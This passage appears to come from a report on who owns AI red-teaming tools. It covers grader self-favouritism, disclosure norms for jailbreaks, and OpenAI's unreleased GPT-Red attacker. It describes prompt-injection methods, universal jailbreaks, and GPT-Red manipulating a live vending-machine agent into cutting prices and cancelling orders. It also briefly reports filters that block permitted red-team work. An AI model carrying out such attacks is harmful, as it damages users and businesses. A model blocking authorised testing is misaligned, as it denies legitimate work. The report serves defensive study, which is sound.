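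Anthropic describes Inspect as part of the same collection at Meridian Labs. Inspect carries the UK institute's name, but a non-profit shares in the work, so public and independent ownership are not clearly separate here.

A non-profit can't be bought in the ordinary way, which removes the risk discussed in this section, but it still has to pay its developers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify who funds Petri now or who decides what to add to it, and seven months is too short to tell whether the arrangement will last. If most of the money came from one AI company, Petri would depend on that company's continued support.

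### What happened to older security tools

Network and code scanners went through similar changes long before language models. The two best-known cases of an owner tightening the terms did not follow a sale of the company.

#### Nessus and OpenVAS

Nessus scans computers on a network for known weaknesses. Renaud Deraison released it in 1998 under the GPL and later co-founded Tenable to build a business on it. In 2005, Tenable announced that version 3 would be closed source but still free to use. The company complained that competitors were selling products based on Nessus while outsiders contributed very little to the scanning engine.

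Version 2 remained under the GPL, and developers forked it to start what became OpenVAS. Volunteers and small security firms did the early work. Greenbone, a German company, was founded in 2008 to sell products based on OpenVAS. It has paid for most of the development since, with some support from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. OpenVAS was still in active development twenty years after the split.

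Greenbone gives the OpenVAS scanner away but eventually began selling a fuller feed of vulnerability tests than the one it publishes for free. OpenVAS users might have hoped to escape this kind of arrangement. A scanner needs up-to-date tests to remain useful, and somebody has to be paid to write them. The same economics apply to Promptfoo's hosted attack generators.

#### Metasploit

Metasploit, the library of working exploits on which garak was partly modelled, is the most encouraging precedent for Promptfoo. H. D. Moore started it in 2003, and the security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and hired him. Rapid7 kept the main framework under a permissive licence, although many users had expected it to close the code, and began selling commercial editions in 2010.

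In 2019 Rapid7 ended Metasploit's free Community edition, which had a web interface, and left non-paying users with the command-line framework. But the framework continued, outsiders still contribute exploits to it, and no major fork has replaced it.

Those contributions probably help explain why Rapid7 kept the framework open. Researchers add exploits for newly discovered flaws, and Rapid7 can include those exploits in its paid product. If it had closed the code, researchers might have stopped contributing. OpenAI has less of this incentive to keep Promptfoo open, because outsiders wrote little of the tool's code.

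#### Semgrep and Opengrep

Semgrep searches source code for patterns that indicate bugs or security flaws. In December 2024, the company that develops it renamed the free version Semgrep Community Edition, moved some features out of it, and changed the licence on its own search rules to prohibit their use in competing products. The engine's open-source licence stayed the same.

More than ten security companies, including Aikido Security, Endor Labs and Orca Security, responded in January 2025 by launching a fork called Opengrep. Several had products that relied on Semgrep, so they shared the cost of developers to maintain a version that no single competitor controlled. Opengrep published new versions throughout its first year. Unlike OpenVAS, it had wealthy backers from the start, but it will need them to keep paying after the original dispute fades.

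The companies behind Nessus and Semgrep changed their terms because other companies were making money from the free software. A new owner may prompt such a change, but an independent company under pressure to earn more can also make one. Promptfoo's limits on free use are consistent with this, since they came before the sale to OpenAI.

### How often forks last

Research on forks gives some guidance about what helps them, but no reliable survival rate for a tool like Promptfoo.

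In 2012, Gregorio Robles and Jesús González-Barahona published a study of several hundred significant forks. They found that forks occur in every kind of software and that very few merge back into the original project. A company that switches to a fork should therefore expect to stay with it. Their sample covers only forks prominent enough to leave a record, so it omits most of those abandoned within weeks.

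Dawn Foster, who studies open-source communities, looked more closely at three forks in 2024. Each followed a change of licence by the company behind a popular project:

| Original | Licence change | Fork | Initial backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | 2021 | OpenSearch | Amazon |
| Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure | 2023 | OpenTofu | Several companies, then the Linux Foundation |
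| Redis, a database | 2024 | Valkey | The Linux Foundation, with several large companies |

Foster found that the forks had contributors from a wider range of organisations than the originals, especially when a neutral foundation managed them. That should make a fork less vulnerable to one company changing its plans. The forks may also have pressured the original owners, since Elasticsearch and Redis both later added an open-source licence again.

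Foster chose cases in which a fork had got started, so the study can't show how often a licence change leads to one. All three projects were also far more widely used than any AI red-teaming tool. Cloud companies were earning large sums from services based on them and could easily justify paying engineers to keep the code open.

A fork of Promptfoo would need backers with a similar interest, most likely security companies that use it in their own products or model developers that don't want to rely on a competitor's tool. FuzzyAI and Agentic Radar have no well-known forks, probably because few businesses depended on them and users could switch to garak or PyRIT.

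## Whether a model maker can own a neutral test

Anthropic gave Petri to a non-profit so that people across the industry would trust its results. OpenAI kept Promptfoo, so it now owns a test that people run on its competitors' models. This gives OpenAI a motive to favour its own models and several ways to do so, but a motive isn't evidence of bias. Experimental evidence supports a narrower claim, that language models used as judges often favour answers from their own maker's models. That can happen without anyone intending it.

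### The objection and the replies

The case against OpenAI's ownership rests on four premises:

1. OpenAI sells models that Promptfoo tests.
2. OpenAI controls Promptfoo's default settings, its development priorities and the graders on its servers.
3. Those choices can change the results.
4. Users can't easily tell when this has happened.

Promptfoo isn't neutral, because its owner, OpenAI, sells models that the tool tests. Other owners have interests too. Microsoft sells AI models and the platform that includes PyRIT. NVIDIA publishes its own models and sells chips to most of the companies whose models garak tests. Security vendors that sell filters benefit when a scan finds many failures. A user who switches tools therefore exchanges one interest for another. These interests differ, since a filter vendor gains from bad results for any model and a model developer gains only from bad results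 for its rivals. Running two tools with different kinds of owner is therefore more useful than searching for an owner with no interests.

Anyone can read the code and replace the grader, which largely answers the concern about control for the parts that run on the user's machine. Even when Promptfoo's servers do the grading, the tool sends them the criteria along with each answer, so a user can find out what they are. But Promptfoo doesn't name the model that does this grading, and users can't tell from the public code what runs on a server. Replacing the grader takes a few lines in the configuration file, and Promptfoo's own example uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. As Promptfoo explained before the sale, that setting changes only the grader, so its servers can still write the attacks. NVIDIA and Microsoft have less control of this kind, because most of garak's graders are fixed rules and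 PyRIT's operators choose their own scorer.

There is plenty of evidence that such choices change results. For example, Bin Safi's eight graders gave the same answers very different scores. However, this does not show that OpenAI's choices favour OpenAI.

The last reply is that customers would punish bias, since many large companies use models from several developers and would have little use for a test they believed was rigged. But they would have to notice the bias first. Even the five stronger judges in Bin Safi's experiment differed by more than 12 points, so a bias of three or four points would look like ordinary disagreement between graders. The threat still has some force, because one careful outside team could find a bias and publish it.

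How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. If the online shop compares this week's version of its assistant with last week's, the same grader marks both, so most of its favouritism cancels out. But if the grader and the assistant's model come from the same maker, the grader could miss failures in both versions. A company deciding whether to buy GPT or Claude faces a much greater risk, because favouritism could change which model appears safer.

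OpenAI could influence that comparison through the default judge, the choice of attacks and how quickly Promptfoo supports rivals' models. It could also benefit from data about rivals' failures, even if every score were fair. The evidence on these four possibilities is very uneven.

### The default judge

For users with an OpenAI key, Promptfoo's default judge runs on their OpenAI account, as it did before the sale. The problem of an OpenAI model judging OpenAI's answers therefore predates the sale, but the sale may have given Promptfoo's owner less reason to fix it.

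Favouritism is hard to measure because a judge may give its own answers high marks because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes separating favouritism from answer quality by comparing the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took a similar approach at Amazon Web Services. They collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts, had three trained people rate each answer, and then had the nine models rate them all. Their statistical model treats a judge's rating roughly as

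rating = judge's general leniency + *β* × human rating + *γ* (if the answer is its own) + *λ* (if it comes from another model in its family).

Here *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. A positive *γ* means the judge overrates its own answers, and a positive *λ* means it overrates answers from related models.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated answers from other models in their families. This second result is more relevant to Promptfoo, because the judge and the target will often be different models from one company. However, two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

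*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer effect sizes for four families of open models. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families and picked the better one, for 9,312 judgments in total. No judge judged its own answers. The table shows how often each family's answers won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Judges from the other three | Difference (points) |
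|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The researchers calculated the differences before rounding.) The average was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4.

The comparison holds the answers fixed and changes the judge. A more obvious method would be to check whether the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to other models' answers. That would have given Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi none, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

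Awuni and colleagues also had people label 400 of the comparisons without knowing which model wrote what. Taking those labels into account hardly changed the family effect. But the labels were a rough guide to quality. The researchers kept the work of two annotators, who agreed on only 266 of the 400 comparisons.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, which gave each word or part of a word about twice the probability on average. When the researchers adjusted for this, the family effect shrank by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, a judge can favour its maker's models even when everyone involved wants a fair test, and hiding the models' names wouldn't prevent it. *UDA* (2025) cites research in which large models favoured their own answers under anonymous labels, and did so less when they were given the real names.

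Other experiments give mixed results:

- *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own.
- In *UDA*, judges' ratings of their own answers on one benchmark ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. With no human ratings to compare against, some of that spread may come from the other judges' errors.
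- *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when models checked short factual answers against a text.

The last result fits the idea that judges have less room for favouritism when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a reply contains B's street name. Deciding whether the bank's agent drifted into investment advice leaves them more room.

None of these experiments involved grading attack results, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues deliberately left out potentially harmful prompts. The 6.7 points also can't be subtracted from an attack success rate, because they describe a choice between two answers, whereas a red-team grader usually passes or fails one answer at a time.

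Favouritism would instead give such a grader different error rates on different targets, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues. Suppose two equally safe assistants each fail on only 10% of attacks. On its own maker's assistant, the grader catches 70% of the failures and wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable answers. On the rival's, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 7%. The reported failure rates are

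- own maker's assistant: 0.70 × 10% + 0.03 × 90% = 9.7%
- rival's assistant: 0.80 × 10% + 0.07 × 90% = 14.3%.

The rival appears nearly 50% worse. Most of the gap comes from false alarms, because acceptable answers outnumber failures nine to one. A user who looked only for failures the grader missed would overlook most of the bias.

### The choice of attacks

An owner could add attacks that work well on competitors' models, or leave out attacks that work on its own models. It could also bias the set by accident. If OpenAI trains its models to resist the attacks in Promptfoo, those attacks will become less effective against GPT than against Claude, even if GPT is no safer against anything else. The conversations used to train garak's atkgen became less effective in a similar way.

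The bias could also run against OpenAI. An OpenAI model that writes attacks might be better at finding weaknesses in closely related models, which would make OpenAI's models look worse. Without measurements, there is no good reason to assume the bias runs in either direction.

Promptfoo's documentation lists its attack generators by name, so outsiders would notice if one disappeared, but a change in the prompts that a hosted generator writes would be much harder to notice. Teams can reduce this problem by generating one set of attacks, saving it and sending the same set to every target. They can then repeat the comparison with attacks from garak and PyRIT. If OpenAI's model does best with Promptfoo's attacks and worst with those from both other tools, the difference would be worth investigating, though it alone wouldn't prove bias because the tools differ in other ways.

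### Support for rivals' models

A new owner could also be slow to support competitors' new models. Promptfoo still supports Anthropic's and Google's models, but this doesn't show that it adds their new ones promptly. The comparison of delays suggested earlier would be fair only if it included OpenAI's own models and covered releases from before and after the sale.

Poor support could do more damage than late support, which users can work around with the general connectors. OpenAI itself points out that the software around a model, such as the part that gives it tools and keeps track of information, can change its measured performance. If a connector passed Claude's tool calls badly, Claude might fail tests for reasons unrelated to its safety. It might also pass some tests only because it couldn't use the order lookup and so had no order to leak. The connector code is public, so outsiders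 can inspect this channel more easily than the other three.

### Data about rivals' failures

Anyone who tests a Claude application with Promptfoo's hosted grading sends examples of Claude's failures to a company that OpenAI owns. A competitor could use these examples to learn which attacks work on Claude, train its own models to do better, or support its sales. Promptfoo's documentation doesn't establish that OpenAI does any of this.

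OpenAI would receive some of this data even if it didn't own Promptfoo. A PyRIT operator who uses a GPT model as the scorer sends OpenAI the target's answers, and Anthropic receives GPT's failures when someone uses Claude to grade them. Owning Promptfoo also gives OpenAI the tests that users run without their own API key.

Unlike a biased score, this use of data would leave no trace in the user's results, so users can't test for it and can only withhold the material.

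### A check that users can run

A team that compares models from different makers can measure favouritism in its graders. The method below adapts Awuni and colleagues' design to pass-or-fail grading.

1. Build the same application on one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the same system prompt and tools.
2. Send all three the same saved attacks and keep every answer. Leave out adaptive attacks, because they would take a different course with each target.
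3. Remove model names and any sentence in which the assistant identifies itself, then shuffle the answers.
4. Have one judge from each of the three makers grade every answer separately, using the same rubric.
5. Have two people grade the same answers without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model wrote what. A third person settles disagreements.
6. For each judge and each target, count the answers that the judge passed and the people failed, and the answers where it was the other way round.

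Suppose the check produced these pass rates:

| Grader | OpenAI target | Anthropic target | Google target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 88% | 86% |
| OpenAI judge | 95% | 89% | 87% |
| Anthropic judge | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Google judge | 92% | 90% | 88% |

A judge's favouritism is its pass rate minus the human pass rate on its own maker's target, less the average of that difference on the other two targets. For the OpenAI judge, the differences are 5 points and 1 point, so its favouritism is 4 points. The Anthropic judge's favouritism is 0 − (−2), or 2 points, even though it matches the human pass rate on Anthropic's target, because it is 2 points too harsh on the other two. The Google judge's favouritism is 0 because it is 2 points too lenient on every target.

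The counts from the last step are needed because errors can cancel out in a pass rate. A judge that missed ten failures and wrongly flagged ten acceptable answers would arrive at the same pass rate as the human graders.

The check needs a lot of labelled answers. With 400 answers per target, and a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of them, the margin of error on its favouritism is about 3.8 points either way:

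1.96 × √(1.5 × 0.10 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.038.

The 1.5 comes from comparing one target with the average of two. The OpenAI judge's 4 points would only just be distinguishable from chance, and the Anthropic judge's 2 points wouldn't be. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. As with a passed scan, answers to near-copies of one attack don't count separately.

Two people labeling all 1,200 answers, at a minute per answer, would need 40 hours in total. It would take less time to label every answer on which the judges disagree and a random sample of the rest. The sample is essential because the judges can be wrong even when they agree.

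A team that finds favouritism can switch to a judge whose maker has no model in the comparison, or use a panel with one judge from each maker. Balance matters in such a panel, because in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues the mix of judges changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across model families.

### OpenAI's outside assessors

OpenAI also has its models tested by organisations it doesn't own. On 16 November 2026 it announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work inside the company as "embedded" assessors. They will study the models' alignment and safeguards, so their work won't show whether Promptfoo tests Claude fairly, but the pilots do show the benefits and limits of separate ownership.

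OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment for its six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest, so it helps to choose its own assessors.

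Accepting free computing is a common compromise. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an auditor, refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts credits for using their models.

Transluce controls what its report says, with two restrictions. OpenAI sees the report in advance and may ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and may say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

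Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say so.

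These terms give assessors more freedom than the earlier sample contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required the company's written approval before publication. That requirement doesn't seem to have distorted one report by METR (2025). METR disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to an unpublished draft, and that its conclusions had not changed.

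The main complaint about the new pilots is that evaluators have too little access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that they would have "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Apollo has since said that its access is too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

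Promptfoo's users can test any application they have permission to attack, and the MIT licence doesn't require OpenAI's approval to publish the results, but OpenAI owns the test they use. The assessors are separate organisations that use their own methods, but OpenAI decides what they can examine and can ask them to leave evidence out.

An outside assessor can also come close to becoming a subsidiary. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. If the deal had gone through, OpenAI would have owned one of the four outside assessors, as it owns Promptfoo.

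Disclosure rules may not prevent this kind of conflict. Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard for requiring evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor without expressly barring a competitor from controlling them. On that reading, a company owned by OpenAI could evaluate Claude under AEF-1 if it disclosed its owner. The standard also overlooks pending job offers.

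Promptfoo's users know that OpenAI owns the tool, but not which model grades their applications' answers on Promptfoo's servers. If OpenAI named that model and gave the date of each change to it, users could tell whether a sudden shift in their scores might have come from the grader rather than their own application.

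## Community norms on permission, disclosure and publication

A red-teaming tool attacks whatever target its user chooses. Promptfoo's scanner, for example, can attack any endpoint the user's machine can reach, according to its setup guide. The limits on its use come from outside the software. Some are legal terms, which a court can enforce. Others are the written rules of a project or a reporting programme, and the penalty for breaking them is a rejected contribution or a lost bounty. The rest are customs, such as giving a developer time to fix a flaw before publishing it, and researchers who ignore them risk little except their reputation.

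### Permission to test

People may use a red-teaming tool only on systems they own or have permission to test. An open-source licence doesn't change this rule, because it covers only the tool. OpenAI's managed Red Teaming service has the same rule in its terms.

Two companies can set limits on testing the shop's assistant. The shop owns the chat service and the order lookup, so it can let a consultant ask for B's order as often as the consultant likes. But the model belongs to a developer, whose terms also apply to the messages. The developer is unlikely to object to a polite request for an order, but a request for weapons instructions, sent to check that the assistant refuses, may break its rules. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit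 that tests many developers' models before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher.

Developers make exceptions by inviting outsiders to report particular kinds of flaw. The table follows Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account from August 2026.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | Accepted applicants only, with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) |
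| Anthropic | Bounty for CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants only, with an NDA |
| Anthropic | Programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, no NDA, no payment |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons in the product | No acknowledgement of a report |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | None | Outside the disclosure programme |

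Google's position is less absolute than the table suggests. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google's vulnerability programme accepts three of the company's four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere. The programme would probably accept an injection that steals a user's data, but not a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text.

A company can publish an address for reports without permitting people to test its systems, so someone who emails it a jailbreak may be sending evidence that they broke its terms.

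A model may block a tester's requests even when everyone involved has given permission. Anthropic classes penetration testing, red teaming and bug-bounty work as "high-risk dual use", and in July 2026 it expected Fable 5's filters to block such requests until it had better ways to restrict access to people it trusts. The filters act on the request itself, so a signed contract with the system's owner doesn't affect the result.

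#### Proposals for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to punish people who keep to stated conditions. Under a 2024 proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, AI companies would voluntarily promise not to sue or penalise good-faith researchers, even when the research exposed a company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

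Researchers may worry more about losing an account than about being sued. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) summarised the same proposal for policymakers in February 2025. Its brief says that companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. In June 2024, the Federation of American Scientists had already asked the US government to act, arguing that outsiders could not check developers' safety claims because the companies banned jailbreak research and released no reproducible evaluations.

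US law is more lenient toward security research than toward other research on AI. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But the Copyright Office declined to exempt AI research from the law against breaking digital locks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law concludes that bypassing encryption or copy protection probably remains illegal for research unrelated to security. A tester who broke such a lock would therefore have a better defence if they were looking for a data leak than if they were looking for racial bias.

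The newest protection is a contractual one, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne launched in January 2026. HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes for other companies. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), organisations that adopt the safe harbor agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their own terms, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. HackerOne's announcement states that it applies only to systems the adopter owns or controls. Adopting it doesn't expand the list of systems a programme lets people test.

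If the shop adopted this safe harbour and included its assistant in the programme, a stranger could look for the missing authorisation check without fear of being sued by the shop. But the model's developer would have made no such promise and could still close the stranger's account. Seven months after HackerOne launched its framework, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that safe harbours still may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because standard security programmes so often exclude them.

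### Reporting a flaw in a model

If a scan finds the shop's missing check, the shop can fix its own code the same day, but a jailbreak of the rented model is a flaw in somebody else's product. The custom in software security for such flaws is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, waits through an embargo of a few months, and publishes once there is a fix. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports between finders and vendors and helped them agree on publication dates.

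This works well for a bug in one product that one company can patch. But a model flaw may affect many companies' products, because models trained on similar data or built in similar ways tend to share weaknesses. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that a responsible researcher might want to report one flaw to a dozen organisations, and that filling in their forms could take a day or more.

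A jailbreak may also have no patch. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and gives this as a reason for not running a disclosure programme for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a filter can quickly stop a known class while the model behind it stays as easy to fool as before. A finder who is waiting for a fix therefore has to ask whether the developer means a filter or a change to the model.

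People can also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy, so the answer depends on whose policy applies. For example, garak tests whether an assistant will recite its system prompt. A shop that puts refund limits in that prompt would want to know if it does. Anthropic doesn't treat the same behaviour in Claude as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its system prompts.

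A report of a jailbreak can itself be dangerous. A useful account of a weapons jailbreak may contain the weapons instructions. Possessing child sexual abuse material as evidence can be a crime regardless of intent, yet only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed gave any guidance on such material.

#### The schemes that exist

Proposals for a separate process go back at least to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), which suggested an independent panel to settle disputes between finders and developers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, presented a longer plan that included a central clearinghouse to share known flaws and record what developers did about them.

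Researchers currently report problems through separate systems with different rules. The 2026 survey covered 12 of these, including AI developers' forms, security agencies and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's form on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, had 53. Most forms asked for the model's name but not its version, the product it was in or the country, all of which a developer may need to reproduce the problem.

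The survey counts OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and Anthropic's HackerOne form, which it classes as channels for vulnerabilities, among those that allow disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint about NDAs concerns the companies' CBRN bounties, which are probably different programmes, so the two accounts probably don't conflict. Anthropic's bounty agreement bars participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. A researcher who signs either one may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

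Reports sent outside a bounty program can go unanswered. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated reply. The evidence included redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon. That is one case, but it helps explain why many people skip the official channels and post jailbreaks on social media. Longpre called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

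FLARE-AI, released as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, is an attempt to build the missing reporting infrastructure. A reporter answers six required questions and up to about 30 in all. The software then produces one machine-readable report and a list of the developers, coordinators and databases that should receive it. If the reporter indicates at the start that child abuse material is involved, the software refers them to the authorities instead of accepting the material. At launch it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so most reporters would still have to send the file themselves.

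#### How severe a jailbreak is

Developers also grade the reports they receive, often by unpublished criteria, and have a reason to give them low grades. The problem with having no shared scale became obvious in June 2026, when the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged cybersecurity jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the jailbreak as narrow. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic said the episode showed the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks.

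Anthropic then published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a cybersecurity jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the jailbreak gets a 0 whatever the other answers are. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects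 it.

The last question matters most for open-source tools. A technique that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Adding a new jailbreak to garak could therefore raise the jailbreak's severity score even though the model hasn't changed.

### Whether to publish attacks

The case for publishing attack techniques is that defenders can't test against attacks they don't have. Once a technique is in garak or PyRIT, a company can try it on its own assistant the same day. Publishing also lets others check results. Chouldechova and colleagues needed the published details of an earlier comparison to show that it had used unequal numbers of attempts.

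Anthropic similarly argues that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers find and responsibly disclose ordinary software vulnerabilities. That advantage depends a good deal on patches. If a published jailbreak has no fix, the model's developer gains less from knowing about it, while attackers gain just as much. The shop still benefits, because it can take a permission away from the assistant or add a check in code without waiting for a better model.

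One argument for withholding some attacks is that people could misuse them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons. One of the two researchers also worked on a study that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. The result can support withholding attacks, because public techniques clearly help attackers, or publishing them, because the two models' vulnerability suggests that their developers hadn't tested the combinations.

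Published attacks also become less useful as tests over time, because developers train their models on them. By July 2026, OpenAI's latest model scored above 97% on several of the company's own benchmarks for indirect injection. Such a score can reflect real resistance to the attacks in the benchmark but still reveal little about resistance to new ones. NVIDIA's *Contributing to garak* describes the project as interested in discovery rather than benchmarking, and comfortable with "moving targets". As a result, a garak score from this year may not be comparable with last year's.

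Attacks vary too much in danger for one disclosure rule to suit them all. A list of polite ways to ask a shop's chatbot for another customer's order doesn't need to be kept secret, since any customer could think of them and the shop can fix the fault permanently. For more dangerous attacks, such as a prompt that reliably gets nerve-agent instructions from several models, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe the work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Defenders would then know that the weakness exists but couldn't run the test.

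### GPT-Red

On 15 July 2026, OpenAI announced an attack generator that it has not released in any form. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes it as a language model trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models in simulated settings. In each setting, GPT-Red controlled something an attacker might control, such as an email, a web page banner or part of a file. It earned a reward for causing a real failure, and the defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

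OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a copy of a published prompt injection contest, using scenarios it had not been trained on. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red teamers did so in 13%. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more attempts.

A second test targeted a real AI-run vending machine, built by the company Andon Labs and located in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results.

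OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the defensive gains are also large. The version called GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. GPT-Red's predecessor discovered an attack type that plants fake reasoning in the model's input. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but they work on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI reports that the model didn't achieve this by refusing more legitimate requests.

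OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys so that attackers can't use the abilities it was trained for. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a hacker locked in a cage. This separation is justified because GPT-Red writes new attacks for each target, whereas a fixed list of prompts becomes less effective as developers train against it. GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to GPT-5.5. Companies often keep older models in service for months, and many would have had no defence ready against GPT-Red's attacks.

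However, the drawbacks of secrecy fall mostly on other people. Outsiders cannot reproduce the 84% or the 0.05%. The 0.05% also describes resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. OpenAI measured it in settings held out from training, but a different attacker might do better. At least one did, using a different kind of attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that within weeks of the announcement, a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

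It also leaves Promptfoo's users with a weaker attacker than its owner has. A company that builds an agent on Claude or Gemini can't find out whether GPT-Red would break it. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, OpenAI should warn other developers if the attacks work on their models, but the announcement covers only OpenAI's models and the vending machine.

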